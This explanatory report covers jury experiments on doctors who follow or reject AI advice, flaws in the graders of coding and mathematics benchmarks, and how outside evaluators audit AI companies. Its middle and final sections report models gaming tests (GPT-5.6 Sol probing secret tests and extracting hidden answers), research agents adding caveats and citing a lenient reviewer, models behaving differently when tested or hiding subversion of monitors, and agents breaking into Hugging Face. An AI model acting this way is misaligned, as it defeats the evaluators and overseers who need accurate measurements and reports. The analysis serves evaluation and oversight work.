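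These jurors were judging one case that had gone badly, and they already knew the outcome. The screening panels in Warren and colleagues' study were nearly always right when they rejected a recall, but a jury would see only the mistakes. Knowing how often the software raises false alarms should help jurors allow for this, and fewer of Bernstein's participants ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. A hospital that keeps good records of false alarms would therefore have useful evidence to show a court.

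Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 American adults a story about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants thought accepting the advice was more reasonable than rejecting it when the AI recommended the standard dose, but about equally reasonable when it recommended an unusual one.

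In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts. Participants rated on a scale of 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

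| Dose given | AI's advice | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Other dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Other dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The published article prints 60.07 for the third figure in the last column, presumably a slip for 6.07.)

Among Americans, the rating rose by 0.42 points when the AI supported the doctor's dose, whichever dose that was, and by 0.29 points when the doctor gave the standard dose. Germans without medical training cared more about standard care. German physicians were more lenient overall and gave more weight to the AI, but their estimates are less precise because there were only 248 of them.

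In all three groups, doctors who gave unusual care against the AI's advice were in the worst position. A doctor with a broken-leg case will often be in that position, and Adam Hart was close to it when he refused to follow the sepsis protocol in Nevada. The experiment didn't vary the doctor's reasons, so we can't tell from it how much a good reason would have helped.

Even the lowest average was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants mostly thought that a careful doctor could have made any of these decisions. Both experiments used a single invented cancer case, and real jurors would hear opposing experts and discuss the evidence together. Still, the results cast doubt on the fear that malpractice law will stop doctors from taking an AI's unusual advice. The greater danger seems to be that the law will discourage them from rejecting ordinary advice that is wrong for the patient.

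Some doctors may order a scan or biopsy whenever the AI disagrees with them, to protect themselves from lawsuits. Bernstein told Axios that he worries about such defensive medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the prediction as plausible but untested.

### Does oversight just move the blame?

Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He says the requirement then makes a flawed system look safe, and front-line staff are blamed for its failures instead of the officials who chose it.

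Toro-Tobon makes a similar case about medicine in *Clinician in the loop* (2026). An endocrinologist sees what she judges to be a harmless thyroid cyst, but an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and risk a lawsuit. Over a full clinic, the extra work and legal risk give her a strong incentive to agree with the software. A hospital strengthens that incentive if it asks for a written reason only when staff disagree.

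Experiments support part of the objection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than a radiologist would meet in practice, so the study shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but not how often this happens at work.

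The same review reports a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. Those who saw a language model's deliberately wrong advice still reasoned less accurately than those who saw its normal advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the training helped, but it suggests that a hospital can't meet the purpose of Article 26 just by sending staff on a course.

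Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before it puts the system into use. The agency would have to publish its case and get approval through a democratic process. These requirements would probably have exposed the gap in Australia's testing of its aged-care tool. Green doesn't conclude that institutions should remove human overseers.

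There are also good reasons to keep a legal duty on human reviewers. The emergency doctors and child-welfare screeners described earlier sometimes noticed errors or omissions in a score. A duty can also give staff more power. Melissa Beebe believed she needed a physician's permission to override a sepsis alert. Under Article 26, a hospital that named her as the overseer would have to give her the authority and support to do the job.

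Removing clinicians' liability altogether would also leave some patients with nobody to sue, especially where the law doesn't clearly treat software as a product. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians when AI products harm patients. According to Bettelheim, the association also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. The insurance requirement makes the shield much easier to defend, because an injured patient needs someone who can pay compensation.

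A court or legislature could also ask whether the reviewer had a real chance to catch the mistake. A radiologist should be held responsible if she had time, earlier images and the software's error rate, and still dismissed a flag without looking. If her hospital gave her 30 seconds and no way to see why the software raised the flag, most of the responsibility belongs to the hospital. To tell these cases apart, a court would need records of reviewers' workloads and of what the software showed them, so hospitals would have to start keeping those records before anyone sues.

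## How reliable are the automated verdicts used to judge AI systems?

A court deciding whether a clinician relied too heavily on software needs to know how often the software is wrong. For general-purpose AI models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks marked by an automated grader. Companies use the scores to compare models and to help decide whether a new one is safe to release. Experts who check the marks have found many mistakes, some of which make AI systems look worse than they are and others that make them look better.

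Most graders work in one of three ways.

| Grader | How it marks | How it can fail good work | How it can pass bad work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Runs the AI's code and checks the results | A test demands something the task never mentioned | The tests miss a bug |
| Answer key | Compares the AI's final answer with a stored one | The stored answer is wrong | The AI guesses correctly |
| AI judge | A language model reads the work and applies written criteria | The judge overlooks something the AI did | The judge gives credit for something the AI didn't do |

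### Coding tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source software projects. Each began as a report of a bug or missing feature, which the project's developers later resolved. The AI model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the grader then runs two sets of tests. One checks that the problem is gone, and the other that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model can't see the tests, and its fix has to pass all of them.

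The original developers wrote the tests to check their own fix, so a different fix can work equally well and still fail. In one problem, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the problem description. In another, the developers fixed three bugs at once. The tests check all three, but the description mentions only one.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after three engineers reviewed each problem to remove faults like these. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. The tests required particular details of the code in 35.5%, checked for features missing from the description in 18.8%, and had other faults in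 5.1%.

OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%) of the 138 problems it examined. The rate for the whole benchmark of 500 problems is probably much lower, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, but it is at least 16%. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks, had estimated 5% to 10%, partly because the projects' maintainers had accepted all the original fixes. Their acceptance is good evidence that those fixes worked, but not that the tests would accept a different correct fix.

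Such flaws matter more as models improve. Suppose a test suite rejects one correct solution in ten and never passes a wrong one. On 500 problems, the results would be:

| Problems the model really solves | Solved but marked as failed | Not solved | Share of failures that are the grader's mistake |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 250 (50%) | 25 | 250 | 9% |
| 450 (90%) | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| 490 (98%) | 49 | 10 | 83% |

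Nearly all the failures recorded for a weak model are real, but most of those recorded for a very strong model are the grader's mistakes. A small difference between two strong models may therefore be due more to the tests than to the models.

OpenAI had an interest in this result because tests that reject correct code make its models look worse. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports that Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history. But OpenAI admitted faults in a benchmark it had made itself, and it published examples that other programmers can check.

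The audit also found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen some of the problems or solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the setting from the software's release notes. A model that remembers the original fix can therefore pass a bad test that it would have failed if it had worked out its own.

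### The replacement had flaws too

OpenAI advised developers to switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the advice in July 2026 after auditing that one too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and two separate reviews then examined them. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken overall.

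The engineers also found more tests that were too easy. This was their most common choice of main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit may have missed other broken tasks.

By then, the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If the engineers' count is right, a model that passed every sound task and every task with tests that were too easy would score only about 75%. The best models must therefore have passed some tasks with other faults, such as tests that enforce unstated requirements. They may have guessed what the tests required, but The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects'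 records of past changes.

### Errors in a mathematics answer key

Grading against an answer key seems more reliable, since a mathematical answer is either right or wrong. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. The hardest can take a specialist several days to solve. The model submits a short program that produces its answer, and gets one point if it is correct and none otherwise.

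In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them. The revised version, released in June, corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12 more, addressing errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Some earlier errors directly affected scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found a fault in its grader for one of the hardest problems. Five OpenAI entries, including GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, had received no credit for correct answers. Epoch also corrected a mistake in the wording of a second problem and reran the models that had scored above 10%, two of which solved it. Each problem was worth about two percentage points, enough to change the order of models with similar scores.

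Epoch discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. The January corrections raised OpenAI's scores, but that alone doesn't suggest favouritism, because the grader had been marking correct answers wrong. Outsiders can't check most of the revisions, since Epoch has published only 12 of the problems. Publishing the rest would help outsiders check them, but models could then more easily learn the answers in training.

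### Code that passes but maintainers reject

METR looked for the opposite error in March 2026. It asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes), most of which had passed the tests. The patches came from five models released between 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers decided whether to accept each patch without being told whether a person or an AI had written it. In an earlier, smaller comparison, METR staff had reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks.

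The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automated grader, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were. METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. On this scale, the automated grader's scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers'. With only 47 patches, though, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be between about 54% and 80%.

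Only some of the rejections mean the tests were wrong. Some patches failed to fix the bug or broke something else, which good tests should have caught. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's style, which the tests were never meant to check. Human contributors normally revise their patches after feedback, but the models had no chance to do so. METR warns that newer models might do better and doesn't claim that the ones it tested were incapable of writing acceptable code.

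METR also checked patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch in only one. This is far below the rate in OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI had selected problems that a strong model kept failing, and METR had not. METR's sample was also small and not random, so the error rate in the benchmark as a whole could still be substantial.

### When the measurement depends on who counts as cheating

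METR is best known for measuring an AI model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

The choice of grader can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests, but only about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers.

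When METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions to reveal what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

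METR then had to decide what to do with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting every attempt in which a model cheats as a failure can understate its ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting these attempts as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative.

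The estimates differ so much partly because success usually falls slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by 40%, and the model succeeds on half of its 11-hour tasks. If reclassifying the cheating attempts raised its success rate on those tasks to 91%, and raised the odds by the same factor at other task lengths, the horizon would rise from 11 hours to about 270.

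The ruling on cheating also determines how the model compares with its rivals. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the estimate of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. An estimate of 270 hours would have put it far ahead of Opus 4.6.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems, based on long-term trends and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account before publication, though METR says the review didn't change any of its conclusions.

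### AI models as judges

Essays and long conversations are hard to mark with tests or answer keys, so developers often use another AI model as the judge. *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) describes a simulated emergency department with 195 tasks in which an AI system looks up patient records, orders tests and arranges treatment. Each task has about 12 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the system avoided ordering a dangerous drug. An AI judge marks nearly two-thirds of all the criteria. The judge is from a different company than the system being tested, so no model marks its own work.

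The system passes a task only if it meets every criterion, so small grading errors add up. If a judge were right 95% of the time on each of 12 criteria, and its errors were independent, it would mark all 12 correctly in only 54% of tasks.

Because the simulator logs every action, Dent could check some of the judge's verdicts. He rewrote 44 of the AI-judged criteria as fixed rules that search the log for a particular action, then re-marked the same work with them. The rules matched the judge's verdict in 201 of 264 cases (76.1%). In 46 of the 63 disagreements, the judge had passed the system for doing something, but the log contained no successful action of that kind. Five of these apparent false passes involved safety.

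The result is a serious warning about AI judges, but it doesn't establish their error rate. Dent's own program classified the disagreements using the same log as the rules, and no physician had yet checked them. We therefore can't calculate the override precision of replacing the judge's verdicts with the rules'. Dent recommends the switch for only ten of the 44 criteria, and the rule and the judge had agreed every time on those ten.

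Fixed rules can also go wrong. The simulator couldn't process orders for blood products, so a correct order produced an error message. The AI judge gave credit for the attempt, but a simple rule would have marked it as a failure. When Dent changed the rule to accept failed attempts, the new rule wrongly passed a system that had repeatedly left required information out of its orders. He then had to narrow the rule to accept only errors caused by the simulator.

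Faults elsewhere in the software also affected the scores. After Dent fixed six of them and ran the benchmark again, GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 4.6% to 12.6%, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 26.8% to 24.8%. The gap between the models nearly halved, though Dent didn't test how much each fix contributed.

An AI judge is harder to check when there is no log of what happened, as with a research paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and US$3,000 of model use per question to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

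The agents did all the programming and ran hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They said the agents had chosen their data and experiments poorly and drawn conclusions the evidence didn't support. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, they found nearly all the same weaknesses.

The agents had also sent their drafts to several AI reviewers, which disagreed with each other. One, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. It identified many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but listed the most serious ones alongside minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims when they should have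 redesigned the research.

The stricter AI reviewer reached the same verdict as the experts, but this is weak evidence of good judgement, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. A proper test would also include good papers. The human verdicts are limited too, because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Expert reviewers also disagree with each other. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees assess the same submissions, they disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them.

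### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, one kind of automated grader is more dependable than a human referee. A person or an AI writes a proof in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, including steps that a human referee might skip because they look obvious or because the referee is tired.

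The proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, shows the advantage of proof assistants. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check all of it. Hales then led a project to write the proof in a form that proof assistants could check, and finished in 2014.

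A proof assistant can't check whether it has been given the right statement to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone leaves out the word "positive", the statement becomes false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The proof assistant would correctly accept a one-line disproof, but the real theorem would be unaffected. Something similar happened with a public FrontierMath problem. According to Epoch AI, several models correctly answered the question as printed, but the question contained a mistake.

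A mathematician therefore still has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, and check that the proof doesn't rely on any extra assumptions. This usually takes much less time than checking the whole proof. The same approach can work for software if programmers can state exactly what the code must do. It is much harder to write a formal statement of what makes code easy to maintain, or of what counts as a good answer to an open research question.

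## What powers and procedures does an AI auditor need?

The companies that built the leading AI models hold most of the evidence about how those models behave and how well their graders work. An outside auditor can use that evidence only if the company or the law gives her access. She also needs to be able to publish a disagreement, and the power to delay a release would help.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access its employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same.

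### Who audits AI companies now

Anthropic started giving outside evaluators access with METR, the non-profit that measures AI models' time horizons. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess.

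OpenAI announced four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor's access depends on its task. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that access can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them.

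| Evaluator | What it may inspect | Can it publish a dissent? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Yes, with redactions that it can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Yes, with redactions whose effect it can explain |

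Apollo's access to staff is the most contested part of its arrangement with OpenAI. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them and isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, complained that assessors also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet.

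Under its disclosure terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction makes some sense because employees can be mistaken, but the most useful thing an employee could tell an auditor may be what the company doesn't want to confirm. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI picked good assessors, but argues that the programme falls well short of what Altman promised.

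Evaluators have already used the power to dissent. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research and development, and wrote that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). One of its objections was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

None of the terms announced so far appears to let an evaluator delay a release. A critical report might embarrass a company into waiting, but the company still decides. The FAA had much more power over Boeing, whose 737 MAX couldn't carry passengers in the United States until the agency was satisfied.

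All of this is voluntary, and some American states want to change that. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An annual audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures than to stopping a particular model, because companies release models several times a year. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have the state keep a public register of AI auditors and take reports of misconduct by them. That could expose a bad auditor, but registration doesn't give auditors access to a company's files.

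### What financial auditors can already do

Financial auditors have a similar problem, because the company they audit also pays them and keeps the records. Their profession has built up written rules for dealing with this, but AI auditing has few. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents about auditing AI as part of a larger system. Nearly two-thirds proposed or discussed an approach instead of applying an existing one. The review's searches ended in November 2024, so it doesn't cover the new evaluators.

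In Britain, a company's auditor has a legal right to see its books at any time and to demand explanations from its employees, and knowingly misleading her is a crime. If she can't get enough evidence, she must say so in her published report, and in serious cases she must decline to give an opinion. Apollo's contractual right to explain the limits of its work is a weaker version of this duty.

International auditing standards also require an auditor to exercise professional scepticism, which means keeping a questioning mind, watching for signs of error or fraud, and assessing evidence critically. This applies to evidence that suits her as well as evidence that doesn't, so an AI auditor who rejected every mark a grader gave wouldn't be showing scepticism. The standards require her notes to let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job understand what she did and why. If she finds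 something that contradicts her final conclusion on an important matter, she must record how she dealt with it.

In audits of listed companies, a second reviewer from outside the audit team examines the main judgements, and the auditor can't issue her report until that review is complete. The reviewer's power to delay covers only the audit report. An AI evaluator could adopt the same rule for its own reports without asking any developer's permission.

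American law also bars auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit. AI evaluators have no such rule. Accenture is evaluating Anthropic's models. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic pays for that work and that the two companies also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such arrangements.

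Audit regulators have begun to address automated tools. In 2024 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors of American public companies, adopted rules on technology-assisted analysis. They cover how auditors should investigate items that software picks out and check the reliability of electronic information. In June 2025 Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance on using and documenting AI in audits, along with a review of how the six largest firms approve automated tools. The review found that the firms weren't formally monitoring how the tools affected audit quality, much like a hospital that buys sepsis software and never checks its alerts.

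Written rules don't guarantee good audits. In 2023 the Financial Reporting Council fined KPMG £21 million for failings, including a lack of scepticism, in its audits of Carillion, a British construction company that had collapsed in 2018.

### Which practices carry over

Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's is the easiest practice to copy from other fields. An auditor can remove the automated grader's mark from a transcript (the record of what an AI system wrote and did), much as a fingerprint examiner first studies the crime-scene print on its own. This is harder when the transcript is too long for anyone to read. If the auditor relies on an AI-written summary, a machine has already influenced her, even if the mark is hidden.

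AI auditors can also use arbitration when a person and an automated grader disagree, provided the arbiters don't know which verdict came from the machine. Breast-screening panels knew when only the AI had flagged a scan, and may have judged those flags more harshly. Arbitration can't catch mistakes that the person and the grader share, so auditors also have to sample cases on which the two agreed. Screening programmes eventually learn about some of these mistakes when a woman develops cancer. An AI company may get no such feedback, so sampling matters more there.

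The practice of logging reasons for overrides needs little change for AI audit. Others can check an entry such as "The agent had permission to delete this file."

Machine priority has the narrowest use. It makes sense where the question is precise and the machine is plainly better at answering it, such as whether a command ran or whether a formal proof follows from its assumptions. It makes much less sense when an AI judge decides whether another model was being deceptive. Auditors should also settle these rules before they see any results. The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied so much with how METR treated cheating that anyone free to choose the treatment afterwards could have picked the result they wanted.

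### An audit of 1,000 transcripts

Suppose a developer gives an AI agent 1,000 tasks, and an automated grader checks each transcript for forbidden actions, such as deleting files the agent was told to leave alone. The grader flags 80 transcripts and passes 920. The auditors have time to read 280.

1. They write down what counts as a violation and agree that the system log will settle whether the agent deleted a file.
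2. They take all 80 flagged transcripts and pick 200 of the other 920 at random.
3. They remove the grader's marks and shuffle the pile.
4. A reviewer reads each transcript and records her verdict and her reason.
5. Arbiters decide the discordant cases without knowing whose verdict is whose. They also get 40 cases on which the reviewer and the grader agreed.

The reviewer disagrees with the grader on 38 transcripts, and the arbiters side with her on 30 of them, an override precision of 79%. The arbiters change none of the 40 verdicts on which she and the grader agree.

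| | Flagged by grader | Passed by grader |
|---|---:|---:|
| Transcripts | 80 | 920 |
| Transcripts read | 80 | 200 |
| Grader's mistakes found | 24 | 6 |
| Estimated mistakes in the whole group | 24 | 28 |

The auditors read every flagged transcript, so only the passed group needs an uncertainty interval. They found mistakes in 6 of 200, or 3%. For a share p found in a sample of n, the Wilson interval, a standard method that copes well with rare events, is

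[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives 1.4% to 6.4%, or between 13 and 59 missed violations among the 920 transcripts. Adding the 24 false alarms and dividing by 1,000 gives the figure to report: the grader was wrong on 5.2% of transcripts, with a 95% interval of 3.7% to 8.3%.

The auditors should also report false alarms and missed violations separately. The grader found 56 real violations and missed about 28, so it caught roughly two-thirds of them (49% to 81%). It flagged 8.0% of transcripts, close to the auditors' estimate of 8.4% for the true violation rate, but only because its false alarms nearly cancelled out its misses. A developer who published only the violation rate would have reported a nearly correct figure without revealing that the grader missed about a third of violations.

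If the auditors had read only the flagged transcripts, they would have found 24 mistakes and reported an error rate of 2.4%. Even if they had found no violations in the 200 passed transcripts, the grader could still have missed up to about 17. By the same formula, to show that a grader misses fewer than one violation per 1,000 passed transcripts, auditors would have to read about 3,800 of them and find no missed violations. Needing such a large sample is a serious problem for auditors looking for rare but dangerous behaviour.

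The interval accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the final verdicts were right, and the 40 unchanged cases are weak evidence for that, because the reviewer and the grader could still have made the same mistake in up to 9% of the cases where they agreed.

### Reviewing rules instead of cases

Auditors can sometimes save work by checking the rules behind verdicts. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for donated kidneys in the United States. Coordinators normally offer a kidney to patients in order of priority. The kidney deteriorates while they wait for someone to accept it, and nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered in 2023 never reached a patient. Coordinators can place a doubtful kidney faster by skipping patients in the sequence, but this is unfair to those patients.

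The researchers trained models on past offers to estimate p, the chance that someone will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They gave a cost of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the queue and a cost of 0.5 to skipping the queue needlessly. Staying in the queue is then the better choice when

1 − p ≤ 0.5p, or p ≥ 2/3

Two of the models produce rules that a doctor can read, each with a 99% interval for p. A rule recommends an action only if its whole interval lies on one side of two-thirds. The system defers a case if neither model's rules settle it or if the two models contradict each other. On 21,574 test kidneys, the rules settled 93.5% and the system deferred the rest.

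Only 113 rules were behind those decisions, so clinicians could review them all. They might also notice a bad habit that looks normal in any single case. For example, one rule sends kidneys out of sequence when the donor's creatinine is very high, a sign of poor kidney function, even if the kidney otherwise scores well. Past refusals support the rule, but recent studies suggest that a kidney with a temporary injury can work well after transplant, so those refusals may have been mistaken.

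Clinicians haven't done this review yet. As a proof of concept, Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent, which would itself need auditing, compare the rules with medical studies that it selected. The agent recommended keeping 62 rules, referring 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight, including the creatinine rule.

Reviewers would also have to check how the two kinds of mistake are weighted, because a rule can pass the certainty test and still be wrong about most of the kidneys it covers. One rule's interval for p is 50% to 66%, which is below the two-thirds threshold. Those kidneys therefore go out of sequence, although at least half would probably have found a taker early. If both mistakes counted equally, the threshold would be 50%, which falls just inside the interval, and the rule would make no recommendation. Giving one mistake 0.5 times the weight of the other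 is a judgement about fairness, and reviewers could easily miss it if they read the rules one by one.

Automated graders have rules too, in the form of tests and written criteria. OpenAI's engineers found many of the faults in coding benchmarks by examining the tests. But an AI judge can misapply a sound criterion, and auditors can detect that only by checking individual cases. The AI model under audit is even harder to review, because its behaviour doesn't come from a readable list of rules. Auditors could reasonably review the grader's criteria first and then sample transcripts, as in the example above.

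### Where the comparison fails

People in medicine and aviation usually find out about their worst mistakes, but an AI model that hides an attempt to subvert its monitoring may leave no evidence for auditors to find. One of the claims Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If it finds no attempts, there may have been none, or the models may have concealed them. Auditors can get some idea of how often monitors miss violations by planting known ones and counting how many the monitors catch, but this tests only the kinds of violation the auditors thought of.

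Unlike a tumour, which looks the same whether or not the scan is part of a test, an AI model can behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research says its work with OpenAI has demonstrated this. The 5.2% error rate in the example could therefore be accurate for the test transcripts but a poor guide to what the agent does at work. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason why testing a finished model just before release isn't enough, and argues for access during training and internal use. Such access helps because real work gives a model less reason to suspect a test, but a capable model might learn to recognise auditors there as well.

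When an evaluator has more access, the company may also want to withhold more of the evidence from readers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. By November, METR had looked much more deeply into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

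METR could still publish its main conclusions, including the finding, reported in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details could show others how to go faster. This is a better reason for redacting than avoiding embarrassment, and it may well be true. Readers still have to trust METR's conclusion and Anthropic's reason, but a second evaluator with the same access could check both, as the second reviewer does in a financial audit.

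Finally, auditors may have more work than they can do themselves. Three outside researchers investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had six days on site. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

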